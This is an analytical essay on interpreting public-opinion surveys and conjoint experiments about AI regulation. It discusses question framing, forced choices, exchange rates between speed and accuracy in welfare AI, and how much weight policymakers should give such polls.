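Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, tried to find out what Americans would give up for the AI rules they want. Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington public affairs firm, surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI. They then saw the principles presented with trade-offs, and then chose between pairs of competing positions.

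The most striking results are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The table combines the figures from Fathom and Axios.

| What people judged | Cost or rival named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AGI until the risks are better understood | none | 83% support |
| International coordination | none | 47% support |
| International coordination | the US gives up some control | 34% support |
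| International coordination | the US keeps full control instead | 49% to 41% for coordination |

The first row is about whether to slow down and the last is about who should be in charge, so the 34-point gap between them doesn't show that people stop supporting a slowdown once they see the downsides. Suppose that 83% of people want a slowdown whatever the downsides, and that three in five of them want other countries involved. Coordination would then get about 50%, even though nobody had stopped supporting a slowdown. The format also changed. People can support both a slowdown and American control, but in the last question they had to choose between them.

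The fall from 47% to 34% comes closer to measuring how much support is lost by giving up control, because both figures are about coordination. Coordination seems to have lost more than a quarter of its supporters when the loss of control became explicit. Yet it got 49% in the either/or question, which also implied a loss of control. When asked about a single policy, people can withhold support without choosing an alternative, but in an either/or question they have to prefer the alternative to reject the policy. So the apparent effect of giving up control on support depends on the question format, and none of these comparisons isolates it. To do that, Fathom would have had to ask a random half of respondents about slowing AGI and the other half about slowing AGI with a stated drawback.

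Support didn't change much when questions mentioned a downside. Accountability "even if this creates liability risks" had 87% support, and verification that might slow innovation had 86%. This is weaker evidence that the public's priorities survive trade-offs than Fathom claims, because respondents could still call everything important. Ninety per cent rated child safety "very important", but Fathom also found the public split between verifying products before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. People who want children to be safe can disagree about whether delaying products is the way to protect them.

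Some forced choices had wide margins. People chose work with meaning and economic security over letting market forces decide (66% to 23%), and shared decision-making over leaving decisions to companies (53% to 35%). The closest splits involved American leadership, national control or commercial competition.

Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no donations from corporations, including AI companies. It does advocate giving independent experts a real role in overseeing AI, and respondents to its survey trusted those experts most, at 71%, ahead of technology companies (61%), federal agencies (51%) and elected officials (37%). The thin support for coordination is somewhat more believable because it is a less convenient result for an organisation that wants more governance.

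Other surveys suggest that answers depend on what people are asked to give up. Voters in Swartz's poll were willing to risk America's lead in AI, but falling behind a rival is a different loss from letting other countries help decide what American companies may build, so that result doesn't contradict Fathom's. It may also matter whether a question presents the loss of control as part of the deal, as Fathom's did, or as something critics say. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and told voters that opponents feared the standards would give foreigners influence over American companies and leave China unrestrained. Support was still 55%, with 26% opposed.

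### The same ban, at 63% and 21%

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording of that survey, which allows a cleaner comparison. Voters chose between two policies at a time from a set of three. The three were no regulation of AI systems, guardrails (mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models), and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful until research showed it to be safe. Voters also answered a parallel set of questions about allowing data centres in their own community.

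| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
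| Data centres with AI guardrails, or without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

The institute's summary highlights the 19-point fall in support for banning data centres. The share of voters choosing the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points, from 63% to 21%, although both questions described that ban in almost the same words. Campaigners for and against the ban could each truthfully report the figure that suited them.

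Both figures are valid, and the voters were consistent. The figures differ because the questions offered different alternatives to the ban. The toplines list no smaller subsample for these items, so the same people seem to have answered all of them. If so, at least 29% preferred the ban to no regulation and also preferred guardrails to the ban (63 + 66 − 100), which is a sensible ranking. In both sets of questions, guardrails came first and no regulation came last.

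Safety's win rate of about 61% in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country conjoint survey applies only to comparisons with innovation. If they had added a third aim, such as protecting jobs, safety might have done much better or much worse against it.

The AI Policy Institute says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but the question behind the 78% mentioned no downside to guardrails. It described them as a way to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons and from escaping human control. Two other questions either warned that regulation could slow innovation or described an alternative that would help American companies develop AI quickly. Respondents to those questions favored safety review by 68% to 20% and 69% to 19%. The policies also differed, so the missing objection may not explain the whole roughly ten-point difference, but a clear majority still favored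 safety review when the question mentioned innovation.

One agree-or-disagree item is harder to defend because it combined two claims. It stated that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure this risk is addressed. Eighty-four per cent agreed, but someone who thought the risk was small and still wanted Congress to address it could not answer accurately.

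### Rewording at random

Randomly assigning people different versions of a question can separate the effect of wording from that of subject, which comparisons between different questions can't do. YouGov used this method in April 2023, shortly after more than a thousand technology leaders called in an open letter for a six-month pause in some AI development. An earlier YouGov poll had mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% had supported a pause. Because critics objected that the question gave only one side, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 American adults one of three versions.

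- With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the original mention of the letter, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- With the letter and a reply from critics about lost economic and social benefits, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 7 or 8 points, so YouGov could have missed a moderate effect. Support for the original wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger difference than any between the three versions. The polls differed in timing, sample and earlier questions, and YouGov suggests that support was higher in the first because the letter had recently been published.

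The second poll also changed what came before a question on whether AI might end the human race, but about 46% were at least somewhat concerned in both polls. Naming a specific threat can still change how people feel about it. When YouGov asked about human extinction, 43% were concerned about it happening from any cause, but 66% were concerned about it happening from nuclear weapons, even though "any cause" includes nuclear weapons. A survey that mentions autonomous weapons or bioweapons may raise concern in the same way, because these are easier to picture than "AI harms".

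When rewording doesn't change people's answers, the reason may be that their opinions are firm or that the survey couldn't have detected a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a check for this. Participants gave their views before and after reading a packet of articles that described an AI system in either human-like or neutral language. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. If even those articles changed nobody's views, finding no effect from human-like language would be weak evidence that opinions are firm.

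### A few paragraphs of information

Even balanced text, like the introductions in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, can shift people's opinions. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined both. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene.

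Among people who read no statement, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. Even the balanced statement, which gave both sides equal room, raised it by 4.0. That statement also promised policies to promote AI and protect workers, which may have made intervention sound more natural. Effects of this size wouldn't reverse a 61% win rate for safety over innovation, but a 4-point shift could create or erase a preference as small as the one for government over technology firms.

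Even these effects required careful reading. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and about four in ten made at least one mistake. Voters who only glimpse a headline would probably change their views less. The statements also mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic beforehand, which is a reason to doubt that respondents simply repeated what they had last read.

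About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, an effect half as large as the original could have gone undetected, but most of the shift had probably disappeared. A short introduction therefore seems to change people's answers that day more than their general views on AI. Researchers could measure this effect by withholding the introduction from a random part of their sample.

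Deliberative polls involve much more than reading a few paragraphs. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers again. A control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating, so that organisers can subtract the effect of the news and of being asked twice. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a similar forum for Meta in 2023, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. They discussed how AI chatbots should behave towards their users, a narrower subject than whether governments should put safety before innovation.

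A citizens' jury is smaller and usually longer. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two British juries of 18 people, who each spent five days considering whether to prefer an accurate AI system or one that can explain its decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy in two medical cases, but in two cases outside medicine they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. With 36 people and no control group, the juries can't show what the British public would think after the same week, but they do suggest that support for a label such as "explainable AI" depends on what the system is for. A short survey about AI in general averages over such cases without showing the differences between them.

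### Safety, but how much?

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey labelled the safety option "people's safety against AI harms", without specifying how much safety. Suppose three people would accept a delay of at most one month, one year and five years in exchange for safer AI. All three might choose the safety label over the innovation label, and the result would show unanimous support for safety but not how long a delay each person would accept. If the survey had instead offered safer AI with a six-month delay, two of them would have accepted it, and with a two-year delay only one would have.

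When a question leaves out amounts, respondents guess at them, just as they guess at missing attributes. One person may picture a rule that prevents mass unemployment and delays a photo app, while another pictures one that slightly reduces spam and delays a cancer drug, so they are answering different questions.

A design with quantities can measure an exchange rate. Suppose that a task describes AI systems that decide welfare claims, with $t$ the number of weeks saved and $a$ the number of percentage points of accuracy lost. If the value of a system to a respondent is

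$$V = \beta_t\, t - \beta_a\, a$$

then the respondent is indifferent when the two terms are equal, so the greatest loss of accuracy they would accept for each week saved is

$$\frac{a}{t} = \frac{\beta_t}{\beta_a}$$

In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), people were willing, on average, to accept a 5-point loss of accuracy for a decision that came one week sooner. A ministry could use that figure to rule out, for example, a system that saves a week but is ten points less accurate, which it couldn't do if it knew only that people "prefer accuracy".

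Exchange rates also have the advantage that response errors don't change them, as long as the errors are unrelated to the content of the options. Suppose a week saved raises a system's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points and a point of accuracy lost lowers it by 2. The exchange rate is then 5 points of accuracy per week. If people have a 15% chance of recording the opposite choice, the effects shrink to 7 and 1.4 percentage points, but the exchange rate is still 5. Researchers therefore don't need to know how common these errors are. The errors do make the ratio less precise, and it becomes useless if the effect in the denominator is close to zero.

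The average in the welfare study hid a difference between people with more and less at stake. In the British part of the study, 47% of the 739 respondents were welfare claimants, and they were consistently more averse to the AI system than other people were. Claimants were also good at predicting what non-claimants would say, whereas non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant or having claimed some other benefit didn't clearly improve the guesses. The sample's average isn't an estimate for Britain, because claimants would have had much less influence on it if the sample had been proportional to the population. In a survey about policing algorithms or automated hiring, people with little at stake may answer just as consistently as people with a lot at stake and still misjudge what those people would accept.

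Some trade-offs are hard to put into numbers. Officials can measure how long welfare decisions take and how often they are wrong, but nobody knows how many accidents an international AI agreement would prevent, so a survey that put the number at 40 a year would be asking about an invented agreement. People also tend to react weakly to the size of large numbers, so they may take both "prevents 40 accidents" and "prevents 4,000" to mean "safe". Researchers can check for this by varying the number and seeing whether choices change.

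A workable compromise would be to put numbers on the costs that policymakers can estimate, such as months of delay or the price of a product, and describe the danger in words. The results would show how long a delay people would accept for protection against a given kind of harm. They wouldn't measure how much people value each percentage point of risk reduction, but ministers seldom know how many percentage points a proposed law would take off the risk.

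### Does choosing change what people value?

A task that makes people weigh one goal against another might reveal a priority they already had, or it might give them a new one. In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An and Zhu (2026) registered a trial on AI traffic management to find out which. Participants first rate the importance of efficient traffic, safety and data privacy from 1 to 9. Most then choose twice between systems that differ in some or all of these respects, while a control group reads a neutral description that mentions no trade-off. Everyone then rates the three goals again.

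The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026, and no results have appeared there.

The plan assigns 1,800 of its 2,000 participants to make choices and only 200 to the control group. The 1,800 are spread over 56 scenarios, one for each ordered pair of eight possible systems (8 × 7), or about 32 people per scenario. Putting most people in the choice group helps An and Zhu learn which combinations people choose, but it weakens the comparison with the control group. If individual changes in a rating have a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an average effect as small as about 0.4 points on the nine-point scale. With an even split, it could detect an effect as small as about 0.25 points.

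Suppose the trial finds that people care less about privacy after choosing a system that collects more data. They may be justifying their choice to themselves, as the title suggests. Or they may have learned from the task, for example that collecting data can make roads safer. The planned design can't fully separate these explanations, because only the people who choose see the trade-off. Adding a third group that reads the same pairs without choosing would help separate them.

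Something similar may happen in AI governance surveys. In the seven-country survey, the preference for government over technology firms was stronger in the later blocks than in the first. If choosing does change people's priorities, a longer task would partly measure the changes it caused. A policymaker might still prefer the later answers because they come from people who have faced the problem at least once. But two quick choices give people very little practice, so finding no effect after two wouldn't rule out a larger one after nine.

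### Petitions and Swiss ballots

Survey answers commit respondents to nothing, so it helps to compare them with what people actually do. Battiston and colleagues asked respondents whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, which were optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes.

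Inconvenience may explain much of that drop. The polling company didn't allow the researchers to put the link beside the question, so people had to follow it at the end of the survey, leave the site and sign publicly. The mix of petitions also changed. In the group that had read no statement, about 27% of those willing to sign picked the optimistic petition, 38% the pessimistic one and 36% the balanced one. Among the signatures, which came from all the groups, the shares were 12%, 36% and 52%. The survey showed more support for the pessimistic petition than for the optimistic one, as the signatures did, but it did not predict the balanced one's wide lead.

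The best evidence that conjoint tasks can match real decisions comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let citizens vote by secret ballot on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet beforehand that described each applicant, including their country of origin, age and education. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto later surveyed Swiss citizens about invented applicants, described with the same kinds of information. They compared the effect of each characteristic in the survey with its effect in the real votes. The most accurate survey design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within about 2 percentage points of the real effects.

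Such accuracy in a hypothetical task weakens the complaint that people choose carelessly when nothing is at stake. It doesn't conflict with the petition results, because the Swiss comparison was about which characteristics made more difference, whereas the fall from 43% to 3% was about how many people would act at all. Surveys seem to be much better at measuring the relative importance of characteristics than at predicting how many people will act. If an AI conjoint were as accurate as the Swiss one, a typical error of 2 points would be small compared with the 12.5-point safety gap, but nearly as large as the 2.9-point preferences for government and for international rules.

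AI policy has no such record of votes, and one would be hard to build. The Swiss leaflets gave voters nearly the same facts that the survey later gave respondents. Voters also decided on many applicants who differed in many ways, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each characteristic separately. But countries rarely pass AI laws, and any two of these laws differ in dozens of provisions. Legislators usually decide on them instead of voters, and election results mix views on AI with views on other issues.

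Local votes on data centres would be the nearest equivalent. If enough towns held them, researchers could survey residents beforehand using the exact ballot wording and compare the results. The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that the survey would need to reproduce the alternative as carefully as the proposal. Support for refusing a data centre was 57% when the alternative was one without AI rules, but 38% when it was one with them. Such votes would also depend on concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. A close match would show that short surveys can predict decisions about a local building, which residents can picture far more easily than an international agreement on AI in warfare.

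## How much weight should AI policymakers give the results?

Even in a perfect survey, a finding that people prefer safety by 12 points doesn't show that most people prefer safety, though a minister will probably read it that way. In the earlier example of ten people, safety won 55% of its direct contests even though six of the ten preferred innovation when other things were equal.

### Majorities and averages

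In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of the majority's preference even when every respondent is rational. Imai (2020) reproduces their example in *Conjoint Controversy*. It has five voters and four candidates: a man and a woman from each US party. Three voters want a Republican first and a man second. The other two want a woman first and a Democrat second. Men beat women 3–2 when both candidates belong to the same party, and they win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman. But the Democratic man loses to the Republican woman 5–0, so women get 11 of the 20 votes across the four contests, and the AMCE for being a man is negative.

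Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, so it has to reflect how strongly voters feel about that feature. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but hardly anyone would vote on it, so the AMCE would be close to zero. A survey could accurately show a huge majority for right-handed candidates, but a campaign manager would learn nothing from it.

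Imai points out that the two sides agree about what the AMCE is but disagree about which quantity is useful, which he thinks researchers have to judge for each application. In AI policy, the useful quantity depends on what is left to decide. If a government has drafted a law and only has to choose whether its stated aim is safety or innovation, the relevant quantity is the majority's preference on that point. If it is choosing between whole packages, majority preferences on separate features can be badly misleading. The example below has three voters, each of whom cares more about their first priority than about the other two combined.

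| Voter | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | innovation | government rules | international rules |
| 2 | company rules | international rules | safety |
| 3 | national rules | safety | government rules |

Safety, government rules and international rules each have a 2–1 majority. Yet a package with all three would lose 3–0 to a package of innovation, company rules and national rules, because the second package gives every voter their first priority. In a conjoint survey of these three people, safety, government rules and international rules would each win only 46% of their direct contests. The conjoint averages would therefore point to the package that everyone prefers, unlike the feature-by-feature majorities. That is a good argument for Bansak and colleagues' side, as long as nobody describes the averages as majorities.

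### How many people prefer safety?

Lundgren and Tallberg's 61% leaves a surprisingly wide range for the share of people who prefer safety, other things equal. A safety proposal and an innovation proposal can meet in 16 different combinations of the other features. Someone who always puts safety first picks the safety proposal in all 16. Someone who uses safety only to break ties still picks it in 10 of them (62.5%), because the other features favour each side equally often. If a share $s$ of people prefer safety and everyone else prefers innovation, safety's overall win rate $W$ must satisfy

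$$0.625\,s \;\le\; W \;\le\; 0.375 + 0.625\,s$$

If each person favors the same aim regardless of the other features, and nobody answers by mistake, a win rate $W$ of 61% means that the share of people who prefer the aim, $s$, could be anywhere from about 38% to about 98%. Only a win rate above 68.75% would guarantee that a majority prefers it. Of the seven countries, only the UK reaches that level, at 69%, with Germany just below.

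Respondents' slips pull win rates towards 50%, so correcting for them strengthens the evidence that majorities prefer safety. If 75% of people would repeat their choice when asked again, the corrected win rates are about 77% in the UK, 76% in Germany, 71% in the US and 65% in the pooled sample. On that assumption, majorities in the three richest countries prefer safety, however strongly people on each side feel. A majority of the pooled sample probably does too, but the averages can't prove it.

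Lundgren and Tallberg can find out which aim most people prefer without using bounds. In 4 of their 28 possible pairs, the proposals differ only in their aim, so people's choices show which aim they prefer, however strong the preference. About 18,300 choices, or one in seven, should come from these pairs, with about 2,600 per country. Accidental choices would shrink a majority in these pairs but couldn't reverse it. A press release that says "most people" prefer an aim should base that claim on the share who chose it in these pairs.

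Surveys with more features can't use this shortcut. With eight two-level attributes, only one in 128 pairs of profiles that differ on a given attribute would match on the other seven. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, use a model instead. They assume that a person's liking for a profile is the sum of the values they place on its features, plus some random variation, and train a neural network to predict those values from the person's age, party, education and other characteristics. When they reanalysed an experiment in which a candidate's sex made almost no difference on average, the model implied that 83% of the 1,191 respondents preferred women, but that sex accounted for only about 3% of what moved their choices.

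The 83% is probably less certain than it looks. The average preference for women was too small to distinguish from zero, and most of the individual estimates were also small, so a slightly different average would move many people's estimates to the other side of zero. The model also predicts the same preferences for any two respondents with the same recorded characteristics. In the model, the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others, which is doubtful for AI rules, since people may trust companies with innovation but not with safety.

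Still, the method could help show whether the near-even split in the AI survey over who should write the rules reflects indifference or strong views on opposite sides. In the same candidate experiment, describing a candidate as empathetic also made almost no difference on average, but in the model's estimates this was because Democrats rewarded empathy and Republicans penalised it.

Acharya and colleagues also reanalyzed a study that had found only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when choosing between candidates. They estimate that nearly everyone in that sample disliked each undemocratic act they were shown, but many disliked the other party or its policies more. Similarly, a survey could find that only one voter in eight puts AI safety first even if almost everyone wants safer AI.

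### Whose average?

Even a perfectly measured average may mostly reflect the preferences of people the policy hardly affects. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the US and the UK, including the British welfare study described earlier.

The first experiment used 987 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, about a fifth of whom were claimants. Each person considered 36 AI programs that were one to six weeks faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Among those who answered for themselves, claimants' ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. Because there were few claimants, the overall average was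 only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A ministry that based its system on the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't claim.

Claimants also weighed speed and accuracy differently from non-claimants. In the third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the waiting time raised a program's chance of being chosen by 19 points among non-claimants and 11 among claimants. Raising the chance of a false rejection by 50% lowered a program's chance of being chosen by 64 points among non-claimants and 58 among claimants. Across all the levels of speed and accuracy tested, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9% less. Careless answering can't explain this pattern, because it would have shrunk both effects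 by the same proportion.

Governments also like to advertise speed. Before a Royal Commission examined Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government boasted in its 2019–20 annual report that it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. Taxpayers would probably be more impressed by that speed than claimants would.

Officials can reliably learn what claimants want only by asking enough of them. Asking the general public to imagine being claimants is not a dependable substitute. Non-claimants in the third experiment overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by about 8 points, and those in the British experiment misjudged claimants even when they could earn money for accurate guesses. A government that surveys enough claimants should publish their results separately instead of averaging them with everyone else's.

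How much extra weight claimants deserve remains an open question. Taxpayers have a legitimate interest in what a benefits system costs, and the groups differed by only about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Health policy involves a similar choice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS in England on treatments, asks patients to describe their own health but uses the general public's preferences to value it. The usual justification is that everyone pays and anyone can fall ill. That justification is weaker for welfare decisions or predictive policing, because many people can be fairly sure that these systems will never make decisions about them.

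### Standards from environmental damage cases

Courts and governments have dealt with this kind of evidence before. In 1993, a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) considered whether surveys could establish what people would pay to prevent harm from an oil spill, including harm to places they would never visit. People's purchases show almost nothing about how much they value such places, so a survey may be the only evidence. The panel decided that a court could use a well-run survey as a starting point for assessing damages, alongside expert testimony and other evidence, but shouldn't set the amount from the survey alone. It also set strict conditions for these surveys, and the AI survey fails several of them.

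| What the panel asked for | Lundgren and Tallberg's survey |
|---|---|
| A random sample | Volunteers from online panels, with quotas |
| Face-to-face interviews where possible | An online questionnaire |
| A way to decline to choose | A forced choice between two proposals |
| A stated cost, with a reminder of other uses for the money | No costs or amounts |
| Proof that answers respond to the size of the benefit | No sizes, so nobody can test this |
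| Samples from different dates | December 2025 only |
| Published questions | The full English questionnaire |

The comparison is a little unfair. The panel wrote its conditions for estimating how much one side in a lawsuit would have to pay, and a minister who only wants to know which way the public leans needs less rigorous evidence. The panel accepted weaker samples for testing different wordings if the researchers were looking for large differences. It also preferred face-to-face interviews at a time when online surveys barely existed.

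One of the panel's conditions, letting people decline to vote, may matter less than the panel thought. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) tested it in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* and found that the extra option changed neither the split between "for" and "against" nor the estimates of what people would pay. But they tested a vote on a single proposal. The result may not carry over to a choice between government and company rules, because "none of the above" was the most popular answer when Sargent and colleagues asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI.

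The condition about size seems the most important one to apply to AI surveys. Critics of oil-spill surveys found that people offered almost as much to prevent a small harm as a large one, and suspected that respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. AI safety is also a good cause, so surveys about it could have the same problem. If people supported a rule equally whether it prevented a few hundred wrongful arrests a year or tens of thousands, the survey would mostly be measuring general approval of AI safety.

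The panel also put the burden of proof on survey designers, who had to show that their survey was free of known faults instead of waiting for an opponent to find one. AI policymakers have a reason to adopt the same rule, because AI policy has no opposing counsel to cross-examine a poll.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending proposals, includes surveys of this kind among the ways to value things that have no market price. But officials need an amount they can compare with other costs and benefits. A conjoint survey can provide one only if a feature such as price or delay varies in measured steps, so the 12.5-point safety gap couldn't be used in a cost-benefit analysis.

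### Mandate, input or limit

Suppose that a survey met every one of these conditions. People would still disagree about what a government should do with it.

Some would treat the result as a mandate, because how much progress to give up for safety is largely a question of values, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority to answer it. Leaving the question to experts wouldn't guarantee a neutral answer either, because policymakers may care less about safety than other people do, as the elite respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did.

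But survey respondents, unlike voters, haven't heard a campaign and don't have to live with the result in any direct way. More importantly, whoever writes the questionnaire chooses the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute found 63% support for a ban on more powerful AI when the question offered one alternative and 21% when it offered another, so treating survey results as a mandate would give a good deal of power to the people who commission them. In an election, rival parties at least compete to set the agenda. As the three voters above show, a government could also follow the majority on every feature and end up with a package that nobody wanted.

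On a more modest view, public preferences are one input alongside expertise and legal rights. They should count heavily in the choice between safety and innovation, which is mostly about which goals to pursue. Whether national or international rules would make AI in warfare safer is mostly a factual question about what works, and respondents who have thought about it for ten seconds can add little. The survey evidence is also strongest where preferences should count most, on the aim of regulation, and weakest on who should write the rules and at what level.

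Average preferences can't justify every trade-off, because individuals have rights. The average British respondent would accept a false rejection rate five percentage points higher to get a decision a week sooner, but someone wrongly refused a benefit hasn't agreed to this trade-off and may be legally entitled to the money. This would still be true if 90% of people in an American survey tolerated such errors.

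If officials treat a survey as only one input to a decision, they can cite it when they like the result and appeal to expertise when they don't. They could guard against this by stating, before fieldwork begins, which decision the survey will inform and what result would change it. They should not pay for a survey if no result would change the decision.

On a third view, public preferences matter because they limit which policies a government can sustain. Lundgren and Tallberg mostly reason this way, although their claim that policy is "misaligned with citizen demand" sounds like an argument for a mandate. They expect rules that match people's preferences to win more trust and compliance and to last longer. Dong and colleagues argue that public opinion shapes AI mainly through politics and regulation, and give self-driving cars as an example. Worries about vulnerable road users and about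 how cars would behave in a crash attracted media attention, which was enough to prompt policies on transparency and accountability without an estimate of the trade-offs people would accept.

A choice between two proposals is the wrong evidence for this third view, because it doesn't show whether people would tolerate the losing proposal. Ratings are better, and every option in the AI survey scored above the midpoint, so none was close to the limit of what people would tolerate. Dong and colleagues' British experiment is more relevant, because it asked people how much trust they would lose in a government that adopted a particular AI system. The more averse people were to the system, the more trust they said they would lose, with correlations of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for others. People answered one question right after the other, which probably inflates the correlations. Telling them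 that a rejected claimant could appeal to a human made no clear difference to their preferences, so a right of appeal might not win a government much goodwill.

Acceptance is also an easy standard to meet, because a majority may readily tolerate errors that affect other people. The third view therefore protects claimants and other small groups the least.

The evidence on AI governance fits the second view best. It is strong enough that a government in the UK, Germany or the US should have to explain why if it puts innovation first, but too weak to determine who writes the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects, so policymakers should rely on even a strong result only for a limited time.

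### What each kind of claim needs

People make very different claims from the same survey, and some need much better evidence than others.

| Claim | What it needs | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a population average | Random ordering, agreement between samples and wordings, a gap larger than the likely bias | Americans favour safety over innovation (well supported) |
| Size of the average | All of that, plus a random sample, a repeated task, and realistic rivals and features | Safety leads by 12.5 points (true only of that questionnaire) |
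| Exchange rate between goals | Amounts for both goals, tested over different ranges | Accuracy lost per week saved (two estimates, a factor of two apart) |
| Difference between groups | Enough people in each group, and each group's own error rate | Elites care less about safety (not yet established) |
| One person's preference | Many repeated choices by that person | Which patient a doctor would give a kidney to |

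The direction of a preference is the easiest thing for a survey to establish, but even the direction is unreliable for the preference for government over technology firms, because a different introduction or a shorter survey could erase it. For the aim of regulation, "more support for safety" is a safer description than "most people prefer safety", unless the researchers have checked the pairs of options that differ only in their aim.

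Clayton and colleagues' correction for respondents' answering mistakes needs only one added question, so there is little reason to leave it out of a new survey. Even with the correction, a survey measures the size of a preference only relative to the alternative in the questionnaire. A minister who quotes the result should also say which option lost.

**Exchange rates.** The American and British welfare experiments appear to disagree. Americans would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and Britons 5. But the normal wait was eight weeks in the American experiment and four in the British one, so a week was an eighth of the wait in one and a quarter in the other:

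$$\frac{2.4}{12.5} \approx 0.19 \qquad\qquad \frac{5}{25} = 0.20$$

Both groups would give up about 0.2 points of accuracy for each 1% cut in the wait. The third experiment described speed as a percentage, and its estimate was also 0.2. People may think about delays in proportion to the normal wait. But the experiments also offered different ranges, so people may instead have judged each number against the others on the screen, in which case the agreement is partly luck. Either way, a department that applied "5 points per week" to a system with an eight-week wait could be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers can test the two explanations by randomly assigning people different ranges and different normal waits.

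An average exchange rate can also fail to match anyone's preferences. Suppose half of the public would give up 10 points of accuracy to save a week and the other half would give up only 1. The average is 5.5, but half of the public would still object to a system that gave up 5 points to save a week, while the other half would welcome it. Dividing one average effect by another often gives yet another number, because people with stronger preferences have more influence on the result. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* therefore estimates the rate for each respondent first. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of automated recruitment, reports its average effects on a common scale but warns against treating the differences between them as exchange rates.

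Measuring a difference between groups takes far more respondents than measuring an overall average. If two groups each make up half of the sample, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is twice as wide as the margin on the overall effect. If they split 20 to 80, as claimants and non-claimants did in the first American experiment, it is 2.5 times as wide. Dong and colleagues recruited equal numbers of each for their other two experiments, which is the right solution when researchers know in advance which groups matter. Correcting for each group's response errors can shrink or even reverse a difference, so a repeated task is most important when comparing groups.

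Claims that groups don't differ deserve the same care. Lundgren and Tallberg found little effect of left-right ideology, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that it is small. The recruitment study used a better approach, in which researchers decided beforehand how large a change in an effect could be and still count as negligible. A precise result near zero could then show that any change was negligible.

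**One person's preference.** Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that hospitals should share resources equally and the next that they should treat as many patients as possible. Nobody could say which policy the doctor prefers. Asking more than once helps if the person has a clear leaning. If someone picks their usual option 86% of the time, a single answer will be misleading 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers cuts that to about 5%, and the majority of five to about 2%. If someone leans only 60 to 40, even the majority of five answers will be misleading almost a third of the time, and it might be more honest to record that they have no firm preference.

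Each person in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey directly compared safety with innovation only about five times, across three subjects and mixed with two other features. Those answers can contribute to an average over 14,239 people, but they aren't enough to classify each person as a supporter of safety or innovation. A campaign group that used them to target individual voters would often misjudge what those voters prefer.
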